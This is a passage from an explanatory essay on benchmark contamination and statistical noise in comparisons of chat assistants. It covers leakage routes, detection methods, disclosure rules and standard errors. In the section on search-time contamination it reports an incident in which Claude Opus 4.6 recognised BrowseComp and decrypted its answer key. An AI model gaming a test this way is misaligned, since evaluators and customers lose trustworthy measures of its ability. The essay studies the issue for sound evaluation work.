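*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) treats such differences as separate experimental conditions. It describes training a small model on items from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, in four forms: the exact question and answer, a paraphrase, the same words in a different order, and the answer alone. Only 138 of 200 paraphrases passed the paper's checks, so rewording an item faithfully is not trivial to automate. Rangapur and Rangapur paraphrased some of their questions too, but a model that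 had trained on the originals could still have had an advantage.

### Four routes into the training data

The source texts are the hardest part of a test to keep out of training data, because they exist independently of the test. According to *A Survey of the State-of-the-Art in Conversational Question Answering Systems* (2025), CoQA's passages come from children's stories, literature, school exams, news, Wikipedia, Reddit and science writing. A developer who collects text from the web will probably collect many of these passages, but without the questions.

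The corpora are also online. *A Survey on Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) gives a public web address for CoQA's data. Creators usually divide a corpus into training, development and test sets, using the development set to check progress. They sometimes keep the test answers private, but anyone can download the development questions with their answers, so outside evaluators often use those. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, point out that people quickly copy new benchmarks into repositories, discussion forums and other datasets, so a developer who excludes the original website from its training data can still collect the copies.

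Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) found in *Gaperon* that the software that developers use to select high-quality web pages tends to give leaked test items very high scores. Filtering by those scores may therefore increase the share of test items in the remaining training data.

Test questions can also reach a model through instruction-tuning data, the examples of requests and good replies that teach it to behave as an assistant. Developers can legitimately include the training part of a public corpus in this data. Training on CoQA could raise a model's F1 by teaching it to give very short answers, without improving its understanding. If evaluators take their questions from the training part, the model may have already seen those exact questions. Rangapur and Rangapur do not specify which part they used.

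Finally, a provider may train on its users' conversations, including those in which evaluators enter test questions. This indirect leakage can affect even a test that has never been online. Conversational tests that use gold history are especially exposed, because the evaluator sends the correct answers to all the earlier questions with each new one. By the fifteenth question of a CoQA conversation, the provider has received 14 reference answers.

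### The questions researchers gave to ChatGPT

Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024), in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, estimated how much test material had reached OpenAI through indirect leakage. They searched for papers that evaluated GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 between late November 2022 and early October 2023 and found 255, of which 212 were relevant. OpenAI's policy allowed it to train on conversations from the ChatGPT website but not on text sent through the API, so the researchers checked which of the two each paper had used.

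Of the 212 papers, 90 (42%) had used the website, exposing 4,714,753 samples from 263 benchmarks to possible training. For more than half of the benchmarks, the researchers had entered over 95% of the part they were using. Some had also included the correct answers, either as examples for ChatGPT to follow or so it could mark other systems' replies.

Most of these papers predate OpenAI's release of the ChatGPT API on 1 March 2023, but some researchers still used the website as late as September. Many of them chose it because it was free.

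The 4.7 million samples were exposed to OpenAI, but this does not prove that the company trained on any of them. Its policy said only that it "may" use them, and it has not published a list of what it used. Users could opt out, although Balloccu and colleagues found no evidence that any of the researchers had.

The true amount of exposure could be higher or lower. Balloccu and colleagues assumed that researchers had entered the whole dataset unless their paper mentioned taking a sample. This may overstate the total, but they also could not count unpublished experiments and left out text sent through the API before March 2023, when OpenAI's policy still allowed training on it.

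The review's lists do not include CoQA, DialFact, FaVIQ, CODAH or QuAC. The reviewers did examine the 2023 study by Rangapur and Wang, which used the first four of these corpora. They may have concluded that it used the API, but the study does not say whether it did. The review also covered only OpenAI's models and ended about seven months before *The Battle of LLMs* appeared, so it can't show that these corpora never reached a provider through users' conversations.

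If Rangapur and Wang used the website, they exposed about 6,000 questions. That would not have improved the OpenAI scores in the 2024 ranking, which probably come from their study. But it could give later GPT models an advantage over other companies' models if someone repeated the test.

Indirect leakage is likely to differ between assistants, because researchers don't use them all equally. Balloccu and colleagues found only a few papers that also tested other closed models, such as Claude. And if evaluators run Mixtral on their own computers, Mistral never receives the questions. The assistant that researchers test most often therefore has the most opportunity to benefit from leakage.

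Evaluators can expose their questions by testing a consumer product. Balloccu and colleagues recommend first reading the provider's current data policy and choosing a way to access the model that doesn't permit training on the questions, such as OpenAI's API. Evaluators who need to use the website can opt out of training where the provider allows it. If they expose a benchmark, they should report it.

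### When contamination changes the order

A simple model shows how much contamination it takes to change a ranking. Suppose a system has seen a share *c* of the test items in training. It answers a share *p* of the unseen items correctly and a share *q* of the seen ones. If the two groups of items are equally difficult, its score is

(1 − *c*)*p* + *cq*.

The score therefore exceeds the system's true accuracy *p* by *c*(*q* − *p*). In the table, assistant A's true accuracy is 78% and assistant B's is 74%. Both get 95% of seen items right in every row except the last.

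| Share of items seen | A's score (%) | B's score (%) | Apparent leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0 | 74.0 | A by 4.0 points |
| B 30%, A none | 78.0 | 80.3 | B by 2.3 points |
| Both 30% | 83.1 | 80.3 | A by 2.8 points |
| Both 30%, but A gets 85% of seen items right and B 100% | 80.1 | 81.8 | B by 1.7 points |

If only B has seen test items, it overtakes A once *c* × (95 − 74) is greater than 4, which happens when *c* is above about 19%. If both have seen the same share of the test and do equally well on the items they have seen, A stays ahead, but its lead shrinks to (1 − *c*) times its true size.

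The last row shows that two systems can have the same number of test items in their training data but benefit unequally. This could plausibly happen, because larger models usually memorise more. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) added test questions, four copies of each, to the training data of models of different sizes. The copies raised accuracy on those questions by 5 percentage points in a model with 124 million parameters and by 20 points in one with 1.6 billion.

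### How much exposure raises scores

To measure *q* − *p* properly, researchers have to control which items a model sees, because the seen items might otherwise be easier. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, created 2,048 new tasks and trained two versions of each model. Each version saw the answers to a different half of the tasks, so for every task, one version had seen the answer and the other hadn't.

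Each task was a database query or a short Python program with a missing value, and the model had to choose the value from four options. The correct choice was arbitrary and couldn't be inferred from the task, so a model that hadn't seen the answer would be right about 25% of the time. The training data contained 64 examples of each answer, in two formats.

| Model and type of task | Accuracy, answer not seen (%) | Accuracy, answer seen (%) | Gain (points) | Gain on reworded task (points) |
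|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, database | 24.83 | 28.05 | 3.22 | 3.21 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65 | 31.85 | 7.20 | 7.50 |
| Gemma 4 31B, database | 25.01 | 35.67 | 10.66 | 10.31 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98 | 29.24 | 4.26 | 4.09 |

Rewording the tasks barely changed the gains. When Singh restructured the tasks more thoroughly, for example by changing the database layout, exposure still added 2.80 to 5.60 points.

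If B's accuracy on items it had seen rose by the largest of these gains, B would need to have seen about 38% of the test to overtake A. With the smallest gain, B could not overtake A even if it had seen every item. These gains do not transfer directly to CoQA, where a system can find the answer in the passage, so a strong assistant has less to gain from memory. Singh also chose how strongly the extra training affected each model, and different settings could have produced larger or smaller gains.

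Godey and colleagues tested how much a developer could gain by cheating on purpose. They continued training one version of Gaperon, their family of French and English models, on a mixture that included the test sets of common benchmarks. The average score of the version with 8 billion parameters rose from 57.0% to 65.2%. Ranked against the eight models from other developers in the same table, it moved from seventh place out of nine to second.

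Training on the benchmarks' official training sets raised scores much less. An earlier stage that included some of these sets raised the average only from 56.3% to 57.0%. Instruction tuning on a corpus's training set may therefore have little effect on scores, provided the evaluator doesn't take test questions from that set.

Even when test data was added deliberately, it had to make up 16% of the training mixture for a model to match the average score of Qwen-2-7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. No version reached perfect scores, even at 75%, and above 75% the models failed badly if a prompt differed slightly from the format used in training. Their ordinary writing also became somewhat less coherent and original.

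Training on test data also raised accuracy on CareQA, a medical test left out of the training mixture, from 39.4% to 56.3% when test data made up 16% of the mixture. Scores on three other excluded tests changed by less than two points. The model may have learned medical facts from the test questions it was trained on, or become better at their format. Either way, a contaminated model's higher score can include some real learning, and a good result on a new test doesn't prove that the model was never trained on the old one.

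### Whether memorised answers survive

In many experiments on contamination, the model only has to choose among a few options. A chat assistant has to write its answer, which gives it more chances to depart from a memorised one. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues studied this second case in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (2026), using MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. They trained small models from scratch on data containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test.

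Models trained on up to 10 copies of the test problems did hardly better than models that had seen none. At about 100 copies, scores jumped close to the maximum. But when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell back to roughly zero, so the models had memorised solutions without learning to solve problems.

These results seem to conflict with those of Singh, whose models kept their advantage after rewording. The studies differed in model size. The largest model that Schaeffer and colleagues trained had 344 million parameters, about a twentieth as many as Mistral 7B. Also, every task in *LeakScale* had a unique code linked to the answer, so a model could use the code to produce the answer however the task was worded. A CoQA passage might work in a similar way. If an evaluator rewords a question about Cotton but keeps the story, the story could still trigger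 the memorised answer.

Raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models trained on 10 copies or fewer, but cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. A higher temperature makes wrong words more likely, and a single wrong word can stop a model from reproducing the rest of a memorised solution. Long solutions were the most vulnerable, but CoQA's reference answers are so short that a model that has memorised them has few chances to make a mistake.

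The effect of training on test questions can also fade as training continues. Bordt and colleagues inserted test questions early in the training of a small model, some of them 144 times. They then trained the model on new data, using about five times the amount recommended by a common rule of thumb, which is about 20 tokens per parameter. Afterward, the model did no better on the inserted questions than on others.

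Bordt and colleagues found a similar effect in OLMo-7B, a model whose developers have published its training data. Exposing a partly trained version to test questions four times raised its accuracy on them by an average of 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training, that gain had shrunk by 87%, to about two points.

Many commercial models train on far more data than the rule recommends. Meta's Llama 3 70B reportedly used more than ten times the recommended amount. A few copies of CoQA seen early in such a model's training may therefore have no effect on its score today. But instruction tuning and any training on user conversations usually come near the end, which leaves less time for forgetting. Copies scattered across the web can also appear throughout training, and Bordt and colleagues found that models retained items repeated in this way best.

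### The effect on rankings of real models

Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, used existing results on four benchmarks to rank 47 open models twice, once by the original questions and once by paraphrases. Models that had memorised many of the original questions should have dropped in the second ranking. The two rankings were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places.

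They also tested whether their method would detect cheating, using models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the test questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one of these models fell 17 places and another fell 10 when paraphrases replaced the original questions. The method misses a model that has memorised the paraphrases, but a further comparison with newly written questions detected this. That comparison also ranked the 47 models in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.972.

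This is good evidence that contamination had not greatly changed the ranking of those 47 models. The study gives less support to the title's other claim, that contamination inflates scores. Xiao and Cheng compared each model's advantage on the original questions with Llama 2's, and the typical difference was zero. That could mean all the models had memorised about the same amount, or that none had memorised much. Llama 2 is not a perfectly clean baseline either. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite an audit by its developers that found contamination in more than 16% of MMLU, one of the four benchmarks.

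The result is also less reassuring for a comparison of a few commercial assistants. None of the 47 models was a closed product that may learn from evaluators' conversations. They also varied widely in ability, so a small unfair advantage would rarely move one past many others. In a simulation, Xiao and Cheng had to give half of the models an extra 16 percentage points on half of the questions before the ranking changed noticeably. A much smaller advantage would be enough to swap two systems with nearly equal scores, such as GPT-4 and Claude in *The Battle of LLMs*, which had ROUGE-1 scores of 0.30 and 0.295 on CoQA.

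## Whether outsiders can tell that a model has seen the test

Readers can't rule out contamination as the cause of a gap as small as the one between GPT-4 and Claude on CoQA without knowing whether either model was trained on that dataset. Providers publish some information about their training data, and researchers can check a model's answers for signs of contamination.

### What providers disclose

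*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they publish about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and companies were most secretive about training data and computing power. Part of the fall may come from new criteria and companies added to the index. Secrecy is also partly a choice, since IBM scored 95, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

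The European Union's AI Act requires providers to publish a summary of each general-purpose model's training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires them to name a public dataset only if it exceeds 3% of all the public data they used of that type, such as text. CoQA and its passages total roughly 3 million words, so a provider would have to name CoQA only if all the public text datasets it used totaled less than about 100 million words.

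OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text. The only public dataset it names is Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and it describes the others only in general terms. CoQA could be in Common Crawl, among the unnamed datasets, or in neither. The summary also states that OpenAI may train on ChatGPT conversations, subject to users' privacy settings, so test questions could also have entered the training data through users' chats, but this is unconfirmed.

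The template also asks for the websites that supplied the most content, but OpenAI lists only types of site. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, had found 39 summaries by August 2026, and none named the websites. According to the lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), most providers also did not state which version of Common Crawl they used. If they had, outsiders could at least search that version for test questions.

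Stricter enforcement would help only a little, because the European Commission does not plan to check whether a provider used specific content. It recommends that providers tell rights holders, on request, whether they collected material from a particular website. CoQA's creators might learn that a company had copied their own site, but if the company said it had not, it could still have collected copies from other sites. For models released before 2 August 2025, providers have until August 2027 to publish a summary, and most of the systems in *The Battle of LLMs* are already unavailable.

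California's rules are vaguer. Since January 2026, section 3111 of the California Civil Code, added by AB 2013, has required a "high-level summary of the datasets" behind a generative AI system. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is only a few paragraphs long and names no dataset. The law firm Goodwin, in *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), describes Anthropic's document as more structured and expects other developers to follow these two examples.

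Some developers also report that they search their training data for test items and remove them, a process called decontamination. *Benchmark Contamination*, notes on the system card (Anthropic's published account of testing) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes some leakage as inevitable despite such filtering. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2025) explain in *DCR* that developers usually look for matching sequences of words because more thorough methods take a lot of resources and barely improve the model.

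A provider could confirm that it had trained on CoQA by saying so, but a reader can't conclude from any of these documents that a provider did not train on it.

### Asking a model to complete a test item

Without a full list of the training data, an outsider has to look for traces of the test in what the model writes. The simplest method is to show the model part of a test item and ask for the rest. This can be done in any chat window, but a model can often guess the missing words without having seen the item.

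Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, ran two versions of this test on six models, using 513 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In one version, they hid a wrong option, told the model which option was correct, and asked for the hidden option's exact wording. In the other, they removed a word from the question. They flagged a question as contaminated if the model supplied the missing word or at least half of the hidden option. On average, the models met this standard on 72.5% of the questions.

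That figure is hard to interpret because Reddy M and Karmakar compared it with blind guessing, which would find the missing word about 0.002% of the time. A model can complete "Water boils at 100 degrees ___" without having seen a particular exam. A better baseline would be the models' success on similar questions written after their training. The models also reproduced a wrong option exactly for 14.2% of the questions. This is stronger evidence that they had seen the test, although some wrong options are easy to guess too, such as the missing number in 10, 20, 30 and ___.

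The test seems especially unreliable for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. DeepSeek-R1 never reproduced a missing word or option exactly, but it produced at least half of the hidden option for 76.6% of questions. Reddy M and Karmakar interpret this as a distinctive kind of memorisation. A simpler explanation is that their software misread its replies, because a long reply can contain half of an option's words without matching it exactly. DeepSeek-R1 also scored only 29.2% on ordinary four-option MMLU questions, barely better than guessing, while the small model GPT-4o-mini scored 52.9%.

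### Tests that use word probabilities

An evaluator who can see the probabilities a model assigns to tokens can run a more carefully controlled test. A corpus file lists its items in a fixed order, and a model that was not trained on the file should not assign that order a higher probability than any other. The evaluator joins the items in the published order, adds up the log probabilities the model assigns to the tokens, and then repeats this with many shuffled orders.

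If *k* of *m* shuffled orders score at least as high as the published one, the *p*-value is (*k* + 1)/(*m* + 1). For example, if the published order scores higher than all 99 shuffled ones, the *p*-value is 0.01, so a model that had never seen the file would produce this result at most 1% of the time.

This false-alarm rate holds only if the published order is arbitrary. On CoQA, the evaluator has to shuffle whole conversations and keep the questions within each one in order, because a follow-up such as "Who?" naturally comes after the question it refers to. The test can also miss contamination, for example if the developer shuffled the items before training or collected them from many pages.

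Another approach, called membership inference, tries to use a model's predictions to tell whether a text was in its training data. The basic version measures the probability the model assigns to the whole text. A variant called Min-K% looks only at the least probable words, on the assumption that a text the model was trained on will contain few very improbable ones. Both can wrongly flag text that is easy to predict, such as a children's story. To allow for this, the zlib method takes into account how much an ordinary compression program can shrink the text.

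*Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on 11 open-weight models with known training data. The table shows how many of the datasets in the training data each method detected when its threshold allowed false alarms on 5% of unseen datasets. The last two columns apply these rates to an evaluator who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the model has seen a dataset.

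| Method | Needs word probabilities? | Seen datasets detected (%) | Chance of exposure after an alarm (%) | Chance of exposure after no alarm (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall probability | Yes | 12.0 | 71 | 48 |
| Min-K% | Yes | 13.4 | 73 | 48 |
| zlib | Yes | 14.7 | 75 | 47 |
| CoDeC | Yes | 69.8 | 93 | 24 |
| LCS, by Lau and colleagues | No | 89.3 | 95 | 10 |

If a method that detects a share *D* of seen datasets raises no alarm, the chance that the model has seen the test is (1 − *D*)/((1 − *D*) + 0.95). For each of the first three methods, that chance is close to the evaluator's initial 50%. The two stronger methods, CoDeC and LCS, measure how predictions change when the model first sees other examples from the same corpus. Only CoDeC needs word probabilities, which major providers increasingly withhold.

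### An audit that needs only the model's text

For LCS, the auditor gives the model the beginning of a document and checks whether it produces the correct next token. The auditor then repeats the request with excerpts from three similar documents placed before it. The excerpts usually help a model that has not seen the corpus, because they show what such documents look like, but they are more likely to interfere if the model has memorised the document.

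The score is the share of changed predictions that went from right to wrong. In one example using a patent text from a small model's training data, the excerpts corrected two of the model's predictions and made 11 wrong, for a score of 0.85. On a patent text from 2025, they corrected ten and made one wrong, for a score of 0.09. Only about a tenth of predictions change, so the method concentrates on 16 promising positions in each document. An audit of 100 documents therefore takes at most 3,200 requests.

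The detection rate of 89.3% rests on few cases. The rates for individual models, such as 84.6% and 92.3%, are consistent with 11 and 12 detections out of 13 datasets. All the unseen datasets were newer than the models, so the method may partly respond to differences in subject or style, as Lau and colleagues acknowledge. A positive result on CoQA would not prove that the model had seen the questions, because it might have learned the passages from other websites.

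The method did much worse on five recent models that Lau and colleagues tested through commercial APIs. It requires a model to continue a document as if the model had written the beginning itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 usually replied as assistants instead and produced the correct token at only about 1% of positions, so Lau and colleagues call the method unreliable for both. For Kimi-k2.6 and two DeepSeek models, datasets that the models had probably seen did not score clearly higher than datasets from 2026.

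MMLU scored no higher than the new datasets on any of the five models, even though copies of it are all over the web. Lau and colleagues suggest that strong models predict familiar text so well that extra excerpts change very few of their answers. The method could therefore become less sensitive as models improve. It also requires developers to write the beginning of a model's reply, which some providers no longer allow. Nobody can measure its false-alarm rate on the commercial models without knowing what data those models were trained on.

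### Comparing original and rewritten questions

An outsider can also compare a model's scores on original and reworded questions, as Xiao and Cheng did. Reddy M and Karmakar tried this with 100 MMLU questions. Average accuracy was 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on paraphrases, and 54.5% on versions that described key terms indirectly. But their results by subject imply 66.0% on the originals, so at least one of the figures is probably wrong.

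GPT-4o scored 8.9 points higher on the paraphrases than on the originals. It had written the paraphrases itself, so the wording may have suited it, or some questions may have become easier. Rewording can change a question's difficulty as well as its familiarity, so a lower score does not prove contamination. Contamination is also possible when the score stays the same, since the models in *LeakScale* kept their advantage on reworded tasks.

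Translation can hide contamination even better. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) trained four small models on Arabic translations of test questions, then tested them on the English originals. With all the translations included, MMLU scores rose by 2.8 to 11.3 points. Some of the gain may come from extra practice with multiple-choice questions, because the comparison models had less training overall.

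Min-K%++, a later version of Min-K%, did no better than chance at identifying the MMLU questions whose translations the models had seen. A version of the completion test gave a clear signal for only some models. Abbas and colleagues propose checking whether a model gives the same answer to a question in English, Arabic and French. Three of the four models did so more often after exposure. But a strong assistant that had never seen the test would also give the same answer in all three languages if it knew the answer.

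XQuAD, like CoQA, includes a passage with each question, and the results on it were mixed. Two models improved steadily with exposure, one showed no consistent trend, and the fourth model's score collapsed when the training included all the translations. Exposure therefore doesn't always help when the passage already contains the answer.

### Why a negative result proves little

Completion tests and LCS require the model to reproduce text from its training data. A provider may train its assistant not to reproduce such text, or add a filter that blocks long copied passages. The model then returns a refusal or a summary whether or not it has memorised the text. The Claude models tended to answer as assistants, which had a similar effect on the audit.

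A model can benefit from a test without being able to recite it. It may have learned from translations of the test, or learned from CoQA's training questions to give very short answers. An evaluator who finds no copied text can report that one check did not find one form of contamination. Writing "We found no evidence of contamination" overstates that result unless the evaluator also shows how often the check detects contamination in models of the same kind.

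### New, private and regularly replaced questions

Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by writing new questions. A model can't have trained on questions that did not yet exist, so the evaluator mainly needs to know when the training data ends. The European summaries have to give this date. OpenAI reports that it collected some of GPT-6 Astra's data as late as 6 August 2026, four weeks before the model's release, so questions written in July could have been in the training data.

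*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) is a new version of BrowseComp, a test that asks for facts that are hard to find on the web. According to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, it uses only facts from the previous 90 days. People took about as long on the new questions as on the old ones and solved a similar number, but models scored about 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, even with search tools, and their ranking changed considerably.

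The Decoder attributes the drop to the loss of a "memory shortcut". This is probably part of the reason, since all the models scored below 2% on the new questions without web access. But a model can learn an old fact from a newspaper without being trained on BrowseComp. Recent events may also have fewer web pages about them, which would make the search harder for a model even if people did equally well on the old and new questions. Some of the gap may therefore have causes other than contamination.

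An evaluator can account for some of the difference in difficulty between old and new questions by giving both to several assistants. Suppose assistant A scores 84% on CoQA and 80% on newly written conversations, while assistant B scores 86% and 75%. If the new questions differ only in being harder, both scores should fall by similar amounts. B's score falls by seven points more than A's, so B either had an advantage on the old questions or has a weakness on the new ones. In either case, the new scores are a better guide for a buyer whose customers will ask unfamiliar questions.

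Keeping a test private prevents copies from spreading across the web, so the evaluator can use it for longer. But testing a closed model sends the questions to the provider's servers. Anthropic keeps all prompts sent to Claude Fable 5 for 30 days, and *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that some evaluators withheld their private prompts for this reason. A provider can store prompts without training on them, but the evaluator can't check what happens to them. When a test is private, outsiders also can't check the questions for errors or repeat the test, as Al-Lawati and colleagues point out.

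Replacing the questions regularly limits the damage from any leak, but it takes continual work and makes it harder to compare this year's assistants with last year's. Running a saved copy of an open-weight model, such as Mixtral, on both batches can show whether the new one is harder, provided the model had not seen the old one. If the model had memorised some of last year's questions, it would score lower on this year's, and the new batch would look harder than it is.

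Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing a test without its questions. The test's creators would instead release the numbers a model calculates internally as it reads each question. Another model could use these numbers, once converted, to answer the question, but a developer couldn't easily train on them. The proposal still needs a reliable way to convert the numbers between models. It would also need the providers' cooperation, because their products accept text and files, not these numbers.

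### Answers found on the web during the test

Once someone publishes a test question with its answer, an assistant with web search may find the page during the test. NIST, the US standards agency, points out that this can happen even if the test is newer than the model. This differs from contamination of the training data, and the evaluator can sometimes prevent it by turning search off.

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) reports that for about 3% of questions, search agents found the test data and answers on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. Across a whole test, that drop would lower the score by less than half a percentage point.

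The effect can be larger on older tests with many copies online. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the agent Tongyi Deep Research on six medical tests and examined the pages it visited. The agent found the answer alongside the question for 0.9% of MedXpertQA questions, but for 24% of questions on the older MedMCQA. They estimate that web contamination of all kinds raised scores by up to 4%.

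The risk also differs between products. On MedQA, a test based on medical exams, Tongyi Deep Research found published answers for 2.7% of the questions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues report that Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 sampled questions. They were not trying to compare the two products, and the samples differed. But an agent could rank higher on MedQA because it was better at finding exam websites.

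An incident with Claude Opus 4.6 attracted attention because the model went beyond ordinary searching. It identified the test as BrowseComp and decrypted the answers, according to the OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents. The effect on its overall score appears to have been small. When Anthropic improved its checks, it found three more unintended solutions in the model's best single-agent run, marked them wrong, and lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. In a run with several agents, Anthropic removed the leaks behind 11 answers and repeated those questions, and the model still got eight right.

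Anthropic could make these corrections because it had full records of what its model did. Wang, Zhang and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish the searches and visited pages, or run agents in a closed environment without access to test material. An evaluator using a consumer product may be unable to do either, or even to turn search off, as the researchers who compared Gemini's website with its API found.

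Customers want a search assistant to find answers on the web. If a user asks about a medicine and the assistant finds the right page, the answer is just as useful as one given from memory. But the test is misleading when the page exists only because the question comes from a well-known exam or benchmark, since a customer's own question will have no such page.

### What a comparison can still claim

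Xu and colleagues adjust scores for contamination by multiplying accuracy by one minus an estimated contamination factor. In their results, a small Qwen model scored 92.9% on a test of whether sentences are positive or negative. The adjustment reduced this to 46.4%, lower than random guessing would score. They do not present the adjusted figure as the model's true accuracy, and evaluators should not use it to rank products.

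An evaluator can still describe the result accurately: "In November 2026, through the API and with web search off, A matched CoQA's reference answers more often than B. The providers do not disclose whether either model trained on these questions." To claim that A answers unfamiliar questions better, the evaluator would need a similar result on new questions. An evaluator who has only the public corpus can calculate how much of it A would have had to train on to produce its lead, and readers can judge whether that is plausible.

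Contamination usually raises scores, so it can't easily explain why an assistant with more exposure to the test did worse. If researchers had typed CoQA's questions into ChatGPT for years and a newer rival still beat it on them, the rival's lead would be more convincing than the same lead for ChatGPT. This argument is weaker if the rival's developer may have collected CoQA from the web, because the rival could then have had just as much exposure.

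## How large a difference must be to exceed chance

Even if no system has seen the questions before, the leader may be ahead by chance. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a test with 100 true-or-false questions, on which one system gets 50 right and another 52. With another 100 questions of the same kind, either total could easily be five higher or lower, so a lead of two is almost no evidence that one system is better. This is true even if each system always gives the same answer when a question is repeated.

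### Luck in the questions and luck in the answers

A corpus contains only some of the questions that its creators could have written, and evaluators often use only part of it. If that part includes several passages on a subject that assistant A handles well, A's score will be too high. Scores also vary by chance because a language model usually draws its words at random, so an assistant that answers a question correctly 70% of the time may get it wrong in a given test.

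Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from an endless supply and splits the score on question *i* into two parts:

*s*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢ

Here *x*ᵢ is the system's average score over endless attempts at question *i*, and *ε*ᵢ is the chance difference between one answer's score and that average. The variance of the scores (their average squared distance from the mean) is the variance of *x* plus the average variance of *ε*. In one of Miller's examples, the system's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The variance of *x* is then 1/12 and the average variance of *ε* is 1/6, so two thirds of the total comes from chance differences between answers to the same question.

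Someone who cares only about a fixed list of questions can ignore luck in which questions were drawn. Wang mentions a driving test with published questions, and a regulator checking whether an assistant gives the right voting deadline for each US state is in the same position. A buyer's customers will ask questions that aren't in the test, so the buyer has to allow for both kinds of luck.

Some published error bars reflect only how much the score varied when the developers repeated the test on the same questions. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, advises readers to treat such error bars as lower bounds on the uncertainty. On the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test with 89 computer tasks, they separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing also allowed for the choice of tasks and for differences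 in the software around each model, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

### Why a temperature of zero doesn't solve the problem

Answers may vary by chance even when an evaluator sets the sampling temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely word. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the last digit. For example, a computer that keeps three digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gets 100, because it rounds 100.4 down each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds up to 101.

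A provider's servers process many users' requests together in batches that change with traffic, which can change the order in which numbers are added and so how the sums are rounded. If two words are nearly tied as the most likely next word, a tiny rounding difference can decide which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterward may differ. Messing cites a 2025 study by Yuan and colleagues in which accuracy at temperature zero varied between runs with a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points.

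Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, even when doing so makes the answers identical. In the example with evenly spread chances, a model at temperature zero always gets a question right if its chance at the normal temperature was above 50%, and always gets it wrong if that chance was below 50%. The variance between questions rises from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance of single answers at the normal temperature. The evaluator gains nothing and can no longer reduce the variance by asking each question several times.

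A lower temperature can also change the score itself. If the model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly from one third to 1, its average accuracy is 67% at the normal temperature and 75% at zero. Customers who use the product at the normal temperature would get 67% accuracy.

Wang's measurements on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer programs, support Miller's advice. The total noise in comparisons between models was about the same at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8, but most of it came from the questions at 0.2 and from the answers at 0.8.

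### The standard error of one score

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured average and the value that endless repetition would give. For *n* unrelated questions it is

SE = √(Var(*s*)/*n*)

If every answer is simply right or wrong and a share *p* of *n* answers are right, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The range from 1.96 standard errors below the measured score to 1.96 above it will contain the true value about 95% of the time. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

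*The Battle of LLMs* reports 1,893 responses for CoQA. If an assistant answered 80% of the questions correctly, the standard error would be √(0.8 × 0.2/1,893), or 0.92 percentage points. The 80% is only an illustration, because most of the study's scores measure shared words. For scores that give partial credit, such as F1, the evaluator has to apply the first formula to the individual question scores. Miller points out that Meta's Llama 3 report used the right-or-wrong formula for such scores too, which makes the standard errors too large.

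### Questions about the same passage

The figure of 0.92 points is too small if the questions are grouped by passage. An assistant that misunderstands the story about Cotton the kitten may get several questions about it wrong. In the extreme case, where an assistant gets either all or none of the questions right on each passage, 16 questions about one passage provide no more information than one question.

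A clustered standard error allows for this. Miller's formula is

SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*))

where *s̄* is the average score and the sum covers every pair of different questions in the same group, counted in both orders. If a system tends to do well or badly on a whole group, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows. If the scores within groups are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out.

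Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models on three tests. DROP has questions about passages, and answering them requires steps such as counting. RACE-H comes from school reading exams, and MGSM contains the same mathematics problems in ten languages.

| Test | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error (points) | Clustered standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
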